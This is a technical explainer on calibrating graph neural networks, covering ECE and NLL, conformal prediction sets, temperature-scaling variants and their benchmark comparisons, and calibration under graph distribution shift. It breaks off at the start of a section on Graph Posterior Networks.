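# Calibrated uncertainty for graph neural networks: posterior networks, ensembles and conformal prediction where errors are costly

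## Graph neural networks and the meaning of calibration

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data structured as a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Chemists use these networks to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other applications include social networks, product recommendation and road traffic. A network that classifies items normally outputs a probability with each predicted label. Someone deciding which compound to synthesise or which account to block acts on both the label and the probability, so a wrong probability can do harm even when most of the labels are right.

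### A graph of five papers

In a small example with five scientific papers, A cites B and C, B cites C, C cites D, and D cites E. If we ignore the direction of citation, the graph has five edges: A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E. Each paper also has features, a list of numbers that describe it, such as how often each word occurs in the abstract. A, B and C are about learning theory, and D and E are about databases.

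Predicting the topic of E is a node-level task. Predicting whether a citation between B and D is missing from the records is a link-level task. A graph-level task involves one prediction about the whole graph, which makes more sense for a molecule than for a few papers.

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models were versions of one procedure, message passing. Every node holds a vector, which starts out as its features. In each round the node collects a message from every neighbour and updates its own vector:

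$$h_v^{(t+1)}=U\Bigl(h_v^{(t)},\;\sum_{u\in N(v)} M\bigl(h_u^{(t)},h_v^{(t)},e_{uv}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $t$ rounds, $N(v)$ is its set of neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M$ forms each message, and $U$ updates the node's vector using the sum of the messages. The network learns $M$ and $U$ from data, and they may differ from round to round.

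In a simplified example, each node's only feature is the number of times the word "proof" occurs: 4 in A, 2 in B, 3 in C, 1 in D and 0 in E. Each round averages a node's value with those of its neighbours. After one round C holds (3 + 4 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.5 and E holds (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. After two rounds the value at E depends on C, and after three it also depends on A and B. A real network uses learned weights and non-linear functions instead of a plain average. For node classification, a softmax function then turns each node's final vector into class probabilities that sum to one. For a graph-level task, a readout function combines all the node vectors into one answer, which must not depend on the order of the nodes. Gilmer and colleagues used such a readout to predict 13 numerical properties of small organic molecules.

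Averaging over neighbours is most obviously useful when neighbours are alike. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, and heterophily is the opposite. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) gives two common measures. Edge homophily is the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. Node homophily is the share of same-class neighbours at each node, averaged over the nodes. Among the five papers, four of the five edges join papers on the same topic, so edge homophily is 0.8, and node homophily is 0.83. Whether a value is high depends on the number of classes, since 0.5 is unremarkable with two equal classes but very high with forty.

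Much of the research on uncertainty in graphs uses the same few citation networks, all of them homophilous. *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021) lists their sizes:

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Edge homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 7 | 0.81 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 6 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.80 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 0.66 |

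Message passing can work under heterophily. *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025) describes a graph in which every edge joins two different classes and all nodes have identical features, but nodes in different classes have different numbers of neighbours. One round of summing messages then separates the classes perfectly. However, a method that smooths confidence across edges on the assumption that neighbours agree cannot count on such a favourable structure, and results from the four networks above provide little evidence about graphs where neighbours disagree.

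Prediction tasks also differ in how much of the graph is available during training. In the transductive setting, the whole graph is visible and only some labels are missing. The network has all five papers and all five edges, learns from the labels of A, B and D, and predicts those of C and E. In the inductive setting, nodes or whole graphs arrive later. A sixth paper that cites C needs its own prediction and can also change the prediction for C, which now has a fourth neighbour. Later arrivals may also differ systematically from the training data, which is called distribution shift.

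### Calibration, and how a useless predictor can have it

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. As Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro (2019), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, put it, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.7 we would expect 70 to be correct. Write $\hat y$ for the label with the highest probability and $\hat p$ for that probability. Calibration then means

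$$P(Y=\hat y \mid \hat p=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A test set rarely contains many predictions at exactly 0.7. Researchers therefore sort the $n$ predictions into bins of similar confidence, $B_1,\dots,B_m$, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

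Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 45 of the first group and 26 of the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, which many papers would report as 11%.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fixed set of bins biases the calibration estimate and that errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin holds ten predictions at 0.82, all correct, and ten at 0.88, of which seven are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured gap is zero.

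ECE would have a deeper limitation even if it could be measured perfectly. Suppose 60% of the papers in a large collection are about learning theory and 40% are about databases, and a predictor gives every paper the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 without looking at it. The predictor is right 60% of the time at confidence 0.6, so its ECE is zero, but it does not help anyone tell two papers apart.

Real networks can come close to this. Teixeira and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network, a common design, on data from the social network Friendster. Its accuracy was 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing, yet its ECE was only 4.3% after a standard correction. Among predictions with confidence above one half, which a user would be most likely to act on, the calibration error was 17.1%.

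The negative log-likelihood (NLL) catches what ECE misses. It is the average, over test cases, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i)$$

A true label with probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum; one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. NLL is a proper score, meaning that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build on a known result that splits the expected value of such a score in two. One part is calibration error. The other, refinement error, is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the outputs, and it measures how poorly the model separates the classes. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores by one fitted constant, can reduce only the calibration part.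 The split is easy to compute for three imaginary predictors on the two-topic collection:

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Confidence 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Confidence 0.99 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.470 | 0.145 | 0.325 |

The overconfident predictor has the worst ECE of the three but is far more useful than the first. A correction could make it as good as the second, but no change to the first predictor's outputs will improve that predictor.

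### Sets, intervals and coverage

Some methods return several candidate answers. A prediction set is a list of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate; for a numerical target, such as the energy of a molecule, the counterpart is a prediction interval. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the usual aim, marginal coverage, as

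$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for a case with features $X$ and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will accept, for instance 0.1 for 90% coverage. In an experiment, coverage is the share of test cases whose true value falls inside the set or interval.

Coverage alone is as easy to satisfy as calibration. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) points out that the set of all possible labels always meets the coverage condition. A rule that ignores the paper being classified, returning every label 90% of the time and no labels otherwise, has exactly 90% coverage. An interval from zero to a million would cover the citation count of almost any paper. Researchers therefore report coverage together with efficiency, measured as the average number of labels per set or the average interval width.

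Xu, Lu and Giannakis (2026), in *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs*, measured coverage and set size on graphs whose nodes arrived one after another, with a coverage target of 90%. On PubMed, which has three classes, an earlier method named NAPS-U reached a coverage of 1.000 with 2.999 labels per set, so it nearly always returned all three. Xu and colleagues' method, GLocalCP, reached 0.900 with 1.156 labels. On ogbn-arxiv, NAPS-U returned all 40 labels and GLocalCP returned about 10.6, which reflects the uncertainty but is still a long list. Small sets can also be misleading. On CiteSeer, another method, DAPS, averaged 2.1 labels against 3.0 for GLocalCP, but its sets contained the true label only 73% of the time. DAPS was built for the transductive setting, so this comparison tested it outside its intended conditions.

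Marginal coverage is also an average, and averages hide things. Suppose that 80 of 100 test papers are about theory and the sets cover 76 of them, while the other 20 are about databases and the sets cover 14. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised. For theory it is 95% and for databases 70%. Conditional coverage is the stronger demand that the rate hold within each kind of case, in its strictest form at every value of the features:

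$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\mid X\bigr)=1-\alpha$$

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, explain that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions about the data. Researchers can instead choose groups, measure the coverage in each, and average the distances from the target to get a coverage gap. In the example, the distances are 0.05 and 0.20, so the gap is 0.125, or 0.08 if groups are weighted by size. The result depends on the choice of groups, and small groups make it noisy. On graphs, the groups can follow the structure: *GRAPHLCP* (2026) groups nodes by their number of neighbours, by homophily, and by how densely their neighbours link to one another.

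### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can mean two things. Paper D might be so close to the border between theory and databases that expert readers would split evenly over its topic. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and would remain even with more data. Or D might use vocabulary that was absent from the network's training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data would reduce. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning*, count wrong labels, faulty sensor readings and unrecorded edges among the aleatoric sources, and too few training examples among the epistemic ones. They add that recent work has challenged the two-way division as too simple. Unrecorded edges illustrate the problem, because better records would reduce the uncertainty they cause, even though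 adding more papers with the same gaps would not.

To put numbers on the distinction, a method needs a distribution over possible probability vectors $\theta$ for each node, with mean $\bar\theta$. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, use the standard split, in which $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

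$$\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)-\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If two equally credible models both give D the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.693 and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives the reverse, the mean prediction and total uncertainty stay the same, but the aleatoric part falls to 0.056 and the epistemic part rises to 0.637. The split is reliable only if the distribution over models used to compute it is reliable.

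### What the links change

Much of the statistics behind these measures assumes independent cases, but the nodes of a graph are dependent. In the five-paper graph, the features of C enter the predictions for A, B, C and D, so one garbled abstract can spoil all four. A thousand linked papers may therefore provide less evidence about calibration than a thousand unrelated ones. ECE computed node by node does not detect such clusters of errors. Chen and colleagues describe an edgewise version, which gives each edge a confidence based on its two endpoints and counts the edge as correct only if the predictions for both endpoints are correct.

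Calibration can vary across the graph. Chen and colleagues report that calibration error is lower for nodes with more neighbours that share their label, so a single correction for all nodes may be too strong for some and too weak for others. Meneghini and colleagues treat the entire observed graph as a single observation, because more nodes don't necessarily give more information about the same underlying process. The labelled nodes used to set a method's threshold may also exchange messages with the nodes it is later applied to. Conformal prediction, the main technique for building prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, can keep that guarantee despite this if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

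### What each family of methods outputs

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.97 to paper E being about databases. A rescaling method compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on papers held back from training, then adjusts the probability, perhaps to 0.81.

A posterior network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. It gives each class a pseudo-count, a learned number that acts like a count of observed examples. Adding one to each pseudo-count gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. Pseudo-counts of 8 for databases and 2 for theory give databases an average probability of 0.75. Pseudo-counts of 89 and 29 give the same average, but with about ten times as much evidence and much less spread.

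An ensemble consists of several networks, which typically differ in their random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the disagreement between them is used as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels, here either databases alone or both topics. It scores how badly each candidate label fits the network's prediction (the non-conformity score) and keeps the labels that score below a threshold computed from held-out cases. It is the only one of the four families with a coverage guarantee, though in its basic form the guarantee is marginal and doesn't limit the size of the sets. As Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, the guarantee holds for any underlying model, so the probabilities used in the scores can come from any of the other three families. A poor model still gets the guaranteed coverage, but its sets are larger.

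## Why reported confidence is wrong and how rescaling corrects it

Early research on neural network calibration dealt mainly with image classifiers, which tend to be over-confident, meaning that their confidence is higher than their accuracy. In 2019 Teixeira and colleagues found that whether graph neural networks are miscalibrated depends on the graph. Their best graph convolutional network had an ECE of 4.1% on PubMed and 23.5% on CiteSeer. Temperature scaling, the standard correction for image classifiers, reduced these figures to 1.1% and 5.2%. It did not help on Friendster with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message. Among predictions with confidence above one half, that network's calibration error was 35.5% before the correction and 36.5% after it.

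Later work found that graph neural networks often err in the opposite direction from image classifiers. *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* (2021) reported that they tend to be under-confident. For example, a network might be right 85% of the time when its confidence is 70%. In *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022) saw the same tendency on six of seven graphs, while an image classifier that they trained for comparison was over-confident. The exception was a graph of physics co-authors, where confidence was close to accuracy. Under-confidence is less dangerous than over-confidence, but it leads people to check predictions that they could have accepted.

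### Five factors

Hsu and colleagues identified five factors that go with miscalibration. One is the general under-confidence. Another is the diversity of the predictions: some nodes get nearly all their probability on one class and others get an almost even spread, and the range is wider than for images. The other three depend on a node's place in the graph:

- **Distance to training nodes.** Labelled training nodes and their direct neighbours tend to be better calibrated than nodes further away.
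- **Relative confidence.** Nodes that are less confident than their neighbours tend to be worse calibrated.
- **Agreement with neighbours.** Calibration error is much lower where the neighbours have the same predicted label. The measure is $\log\frac{n_a+1}{n_d+1}$, with $n_a$ agreeing and $n_d$ disagreeing neighbours, so a node with three of the first and one of the second scores 0.69.

The evidence for these three is weaker than it looks. Calibration error can only be measured over a group of nodes, so Hsu and colleagues gave each node the error of its confidence bin. Two nodes in the same bin therefore get the same error wherever they are in the graph. The results could mean only that nodes far from labeled nodes have the confidence levels at which the network is worst calibrated.

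Two later papers compared nodes more directly. In *HoTS*, Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026) sorted nodes by confidence and then, within each level, by the share of neighbours with the same true label. On most graphs, nodes with more same-label neighbours were right more often at the same confidence, although results on heterophilous graphs were mixed. In *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, Huang (2026) found that on two graphs of Amazon products, nodes three or more steps from any labelled node were still over-confident by 16 to 27 percentage points after temperature scaling. A node's position therefore affects its calibration, and the effect can be large for a minority of nodes.

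### One temperature for the whole graph

The last layer of a classifier gives node $i$ a score $z_{ik}$, called a logit, for each class $k$. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_{ik}(T)=\frac{\exp(z_{ik}/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_{ij}/T)}$$

The ratio between the probabilities of classes $a$ and $b$ is then $\exp((z_{ia}-z_{ib})/T)$. A temperature above 1 moves this ratio closer to 1 and a temperature below 1 moves it further away. The class with the larger logit always has the larger probability, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.87 at $T=0.5$, 0.67 at $T=1$ and 0.51 at $T=2$.

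To find $T$, one minimises the NLL on labelled nodes held back from training. ECE would be a poor target, because it jumps whenever a prediction crosses from one bin to the next. With $\tau=1/T$, the quantity to minimise over $n$ held-back nodes is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[\log\sum_k e^{\tau z_{ik}}-\tau z_{i,y_i}\Bigr].$$

This function is convex in $\tau$, so it has no misleading local minima. Setting its derivative to zero gives

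$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_k p_{ik}\,z_{ik}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_{i,y_i}.$$

The left side is the average logit the true labels would have if the probabilities were correct, and the right side is the average logit they actually have. If the right side is larger at $T=1$, the network is under-confident overall and the best temperature is below 1.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap $t$ between the logits and equals $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Suppose 100 held-back papers all have a gap of 1, which gives a confidence of 73%, and 88 of the predictions are right. The best temperature satisfies $\sigma(1/T)=0.88$, so $T$ is about 0.5.

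A single temperature gives nodes with identical logits the same confidence, even if their predictions differ in accuracy. Suppose the network labels 200 papers with a confidence of 80%. Half of them have neighbours that mostly agree, and 95% of those predictions are right. The other half have mixed neighbours, and 65% are right. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero and a single temperature has nothing to correct. Separate temperatures of about 0.47 and 2.2 would give the groups their correct confidences of 95% and 65%. The ECE would still be zero, but the NLL would fall from 0.500 to 0.423, and a user could tell the safer predictions from the riskier ones. Tae and colleagues proved more generally that if nodes with identical logits need different temperatures because their neighbourhoods differ, any correction that uses the logits alone has a higher expected NLL than one that also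 uses the neighbourhood.

### A temperature for each node

CaGCN, the method introduced in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, attaches a second graph convolutional network to the trained classifier. Its inputs are the logits of all nodes and the graph's edges, and its output is one number per node:

$$T_i=\mathrm{softplus}\bigl(f_{\mathrm{GCN}}(z,A)_i\bigr)$$

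Here $A$ records the edges, and $\mathrm{softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^x)$ keeps the temperature positive. The classifier stays frozen while the second network is trained to minimise the NLL on the held-back nodes.

Graph attention temperature scaling (GATS), the method of Hsu and colleagues, has a term for each of the five factors:

$$T_i=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softplus}\Bigl(\omega\,\delta\hat c_i+\sum_{j\in \hat n(i)}\alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_j\,\tau_j^{h}\Bigr)+T_0$$

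The constant $T_0$ corrects for the general under-confidence. The term $\delta\hat c_i$ is the difference between the node's confidence and the average confidence of its neighbours, and $\omega$ is its learned weight. Each node $j$ also contributes a number $\tau_j^h$, which is computed from its logits sorted by size and so does not depend on which class each logit belongs to. The sum runs over the node and its neighbours, $\hat n(i)$, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are larger for nodes whose logits are similar to those of node $i$. The factor $\gamma_j$ takes one learned value for training nodes, another for their direct neighbours, and 1 for all other nodes. The formula averages $H=8$ parallel versions of this calculation.

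GATS has only 60 parameters on Cora, and not all of its components improve calibration there. When Hsu and colleagues removed the sorting of logits, ECE for a graph convolutional network on Cora rose from 3.64% to 4.35%. Removing the attention term barely changed ECE on Cora (3.63%) but raised it from 4.43% to 4.95% on CiteSeer.

Graph ensemble temperature scaling (GETS) is much larger, with about 140,000 parameters on Cora. Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *GETS*, built it from seven small graph networks, called experts. Each expert receives a different combination of the logits, the node's features and its degree, which is its number of neighbours. A gating function scores the experts at every node, keeps the best two and sets the weights of the rest to zero. The corrected logits are

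$$z_i'=\sum_{m=1}^{7}G_m(h_i)\,g_m(z_i),$$

where $g_m$ is the output of expert $m$ and $G_m(h_i)$ is its weight at node $i$. The reason for including degree was that calibration error varied with it, though not in a consistent direction. In sparse graphs such as PubMed the well-connected nodes had the larger errors, and in dense graphs such as ogbn-arxiv the poorly connected ones did.

### Calibration error before and after

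Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on eight graphs, averaging 75 runs for each result. These are their ECE figures, in per cent, for a graph convolutional network on five of them:

| Graph | No correction | One temperature | CaGCN | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.04 | 3.92 | 5.29 | 3.64 |
| CiteSeer | 10.66 | 5.15 | 6.86 | 4.43 |
| PubMed | 7.18 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Amazon Computers | 3.00 | 2.65 | 1.72 | 2.23 |
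| CoraFull | 6.50 | 5.54 | 5.86 | 3.76 |

On Cora, scaling by a single temperature lowers ECE by 9.1 points. GATS lowers it by another 0.3, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 1.3 points between runs. The additional gain from GATS is larger on CoraFull, a larger citation graph with 70 classes. GATS had a lower ECE than a single temperature in all 16 combinations of graph and model, including those with graph attention networks. CaGCN beat a single temperature in only three, and in seven it was worse than no correction.

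Zhuang and colleagues reported stronger results for GETS. Across ten graphs and three types of network, its ECE was lower than that of a single temperature in 28 of 30 cases, though the size of the improvement varied widely. For a graph convolutional network on Cora, a single temperature reduced ECE from 22.62% to 2.31%, and GETS reduced it to 2.29%. On ogbn-arxiv, a single temperature reduced ECE only from 9.90% to 9.17%, while GETS reduced it to 1.85%.

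Two re-tests from 2026 do not support that ranking. Tae and colleagues averaged ECE over 18 graphs, and Huang ranked 12 calibration methods on seven graphs. Both included a method that sets each node's temperature from the entropy of that node's prediction, without using the graph's edges.

| Method | Mean ECE, 18 graphs | Average ECE rank among 12 methods |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 6.04% | 8.14 |
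| Entropy-based temperature | 5.37% | 4.64 |
| CaGCN | 5.43% | 9.50 |
| GATS | 5.79% (17 graphs) | 3.21 |
| GETS | 6.32% | 10.14 |

The GATS average leaves out the Reddit graph, and on the same 17 graphs one temperature averages 6.30%. GETS did worse than one temperature in both re-tests. On ogbn-arxiv, where GETS's original result was striking, Tae and colleagues measured 4.51% for GETS and 2.65% for one temperature. Huang used an adapted version of the code without retuning it, so Huang's result may be unfair to GETS. Huang also notes that GETS, unlike CaGCN and GATS, can change the predicted labels.

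The amount of calibration data probably explains part of the disagreement. Huang's and Hsu's groups set aside 5% of the nodes for calibration, about 134 on Cora, while Zhuang's and Tae's groups used 10%. CaGCN did badly with the smaller share and better with the larger one, beating a single temperature in half of the 30 cases in the GETS experiments. Hsu and colleagues similarly found that CaGCN needed more than 5% of the nodes on CoraFull to perform acceptably. The amount of calibration data does not explain the disagreement over GETS, which also trailed in the re-test with 10%.

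The results for NLL are similar. In Huang's test on Cora with a graph convolutional network, scaling with a single temperature reduced NLL from 0.629 to 0.564, and GATS reduced it to 0.558. CaGCN and GETS did worse than the uncorrected network, at 0.654 and 0.650. A large calibrator can easily overfit when it has only about 134 labels to learn from.

Newer methods have fewer parameters. HoTS, the method of Tae and colleagues, has three temperature parameters and uses the entropy of each prediction and an estimate of how many neighbours share the node's label. It needs a separate network to make that estimate. Its mean ECE over the 18 graphs was 4.79%, the lowest in the comparison. Much of the lead comes from three small graphs of university web pages, where every method did badly and a single temperature left errors of 19% to 22%. Without those three, HoTS averages about 2.8% and the entropy-based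 method 2.9%. The effect on decisions was also small. If a user discarded the 30% of nodes with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest was 73.7% with a single temperature and 73.8% with HoTS.

Huang's method is a linear formula with 12 parameters, which lowered NLL by 1.8% on average compared with a single temperature. It also needed enough labels. When Huang kept only a tenth of the calibration nodes on the citation graphs, which left 14 on Cora, the linear formula had an NLL of 0.827, compared with 0.643 for a single temperature. With half of the nodes, the two were level. For fewer than about 100 calibration nodes, Huang recommends either a single temperature or ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the rescaled probabilities with the original ones and a uniform distribution.

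### When the graph changes

In all of these comparisons, the correction was fitted on nodes from the same graph as the test nodes. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) solves a simple case exactly to work out what happens to a calibrated model when the graph changes.

The graph is random, and its nodes belong to two equally common classes. Each edge joins nodes of the same class with probability $h$, the edge homophily. Node features are normally distributed around a mean for each class. The model averages the features of a node's neighbours and applies a linear classifier, which produces one logit that is positive when the model predicts the first class and negative when it predicts the second. When nodes have many neighbours, the logit is approximately normal within each class, with variance $s^2$ and a mean of $m$ in the first class and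 $-m$ in the second.

Consider a node with logit $t>0$, which the model assigns to the first class. Its confidence is $\sigma(t)$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the prediction is correct are the ratio of the two normal densities at $t$:

$$\frac{\exp\bigl(-(t-m)^2/2s^2\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(-(t+m)^2/2s^2\bigr)}=\exp\Bigl(\frac{2mt}{s^2}\Bigr)$$

The accuracy at that logit is therefore $\sigma(\kappa t)$ with $\kappa=2m/s^2$, which Bahi calls the calibration slope. A model calibrated on the original graph has $\kappa=1$ there. On the new graph, the model is over-confident if $\kappa<1$ and under-confident if $\kappa>1$. Dividing the logits by $T$ changes the confidence to $\sigma(t/T)$, which equals the accuracy at every $t$ when $T=1/\kappa$.

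When $t=2$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the model's confidence is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, but its accuracy is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. A temperature of 2 halves the logit, which lowers the confidence to 73%.

The slope depends on the homophily of the original graph, $h_s$, and of the new one, $h_t$:

$$\kappa=\frac{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}$$

The quantity $\rho$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise in the features. If $\rho=1$ and homophily falls from 0.80 to about 0.67, the slope is 0.5, as in the example. If homophily instead rises to 0.90, the slope is 1.6 and the model becomes under-confident. Extra noise in the features can only lower the slope. In simulations, the temperatures from the formula had a correlation of 0.99 with the best measured temperatures.

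Bahi then added feature noise to five real graphs with edge homophily from 0.05 to 0.84. The classifier was a logistic regression on features averaged over several rounds of neighbours, so the test did not involve a deep network. ECE in per cent was as follows:

| Graph | No correction | Temperature from the original graph | Label-free method | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
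| roman-empire | 14.5 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| amazon-ratings | 8.5 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 |
| tolokers | 13.2 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| minesweeper | 12.3 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| questions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

One temperature fitted with labels from the changed graph worked on all five. Such labels are often missing, so Bahi also tried a label-free method called STAC. It estimates accuracy on the new graph from how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold and how often predictions stay the same after small changes to the features and edges. It then picks the temperature at which average confidence equals the estimated accuracy. On every graph this was worse than not rescaling. On amazon-ratings, STAC estimated the accuracy at 81% when it was 38%, and so raised the confidence of a model that was wrong most of the time. Fitting one temperature needs few labels, so labelling a small sample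 of the new graph is probably safer. Without such a sample, a user who builds a 90% prediction set by adding up rescaled probabilities cannot be sure that it will contain the true label 90% of the time.

An attacker may also change the graph. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can greatly increase calibration error while preserving accuracy.

### Whether per-node temperatures can help

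Bahi concludes that if every node has the same calibration slope $\kappa$, then $T=1/\kappa$ is the best temperature for each of them, and any method that gives some nodes a different temperature increases the expected NLL. Bahi offers this as an explanation of why complicated per-node methods bring no extra benefit.

The GETS results seem to contradict the theorem. Zhuang and colleagues tested no distribution shift, so under the simple model one temperature should be enough, yet GETS, GATS and CaGCN all reduced ECE on ogbn-arxiv from about 9% to below 3%. Tae and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage of GETS in their re-test, but other per-node methods did help there. CaGCN reached 1.82% and the entropy-based method 1.29%, against 2.65% for one temperature. The theorem is sound, but it assumes a single slope for all nodes, which does not hold on ogbn-arxiv.

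The condition may not hold even in Bahi's own random graph. Averaging over more neighbours reduces noise, so the variance of a node's logit is inversely proportional to its degree, and its slope is proportional to its degree. Degree disappears from the formula for $\kappa$ only because the calculation compares two graphs with the same typical degree. If a model is calibrated for nodes with 10 neighbours, a node with 5 has a slope of 0.5 and a node with 20 has a slope of 2. At a logit of 2, the model gives both a confidence of 88%, but their accuracies are 73% and 98%. Different temperatures would help here even without a shift.

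Tae and colleagues reached a similar result by letting homophily vary between nodes. In their version of the random graph, the best temperature is proportional to $1/(1+\bar d\,\tilde h)$, where $\bar d$ is the typical degree and $\tilde h$ is the node's homophily, rescaled so that 0 means random neighbours and 1 means that all neighbours share its label. With ten neighbours, the best temperature for a node with $\tilde h = 0.9$ is 0.4 times that for a node with $\tilde h = 0.3$. However, homophily depends on unknown labels. When they added noise to the homophily values in a simulation, the fitted relationship between homophily and temperature became much weaker.

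How much per-node temperatures help after a shift is still unknown. Bahi simulated a shift that affected only half of the nodes, a case where per-node temperatures should help. A label-free per-node correction barely improved the separation of right from wrong predictions, and a version without any information about the graph did about as well. Because the correction had no labels from the changed graph to learn from, the experiment tested the available warning signs more than per-node temperatures themselves. Zhuang and colleagues did use labels to fit GETS, but only on graphs that had not changed.

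## How a Graph Posterior Network computes a posterior for each node

Rescaling still gives only one probability per class, which cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) introduced the Graph Posterior Network (GPN), which outputs an amount of evidence along with each probability. It estimates how much evidence each node's own features provide, then spreads that evidence along the edges.

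### Prior counts plus observed counts

The evidence takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a density to every set of class probabilities $p=(p_1,\dots,p_C)$:

$$f(p)=\frac{1}{B(\alpha)}\prod_{c=1}^{C}p_c^{\,\alpha_c-1}$$

The parameters $\alpha_c$ are positive, and $B(\alpha)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. With $\alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$, the mean and variance are

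$$\mathbb{E}[p_c]=\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[p_c]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_c]\,(1-\mathbb{E}[p_c])}{\alpha_0+1}.$$

If every $\alpha_c$ equals 1, all sets of probabilities are equally likely. Multiplying all the parameters by ten keeps the means the same but reduces the variance. In the earlier example, raising the pseudo-counts from (8, 2) to (89, 29) reduces the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.04.

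The Dirichlet distribution is convenient because updating it only takes addition. Suppose we observe $n_c$ independent examples of each class. Their likelihood is $\prod_c p_c^{n_c}$, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior density:

$$\prod_c p_c^{\,\alpha_c^{\text{prior}}-1}\times\prod_c p_c^{\,n_c}=\prod_c p_c^{\,\alpha_c^{\text{prior}}+n_c-1}$$

The posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the prior counts plus the observed counts. With a prior count of 1 for each class and no observations, the prediction is uniform. After thousands of observations, the prior hardly matters.

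### Pseudo-counts from densities

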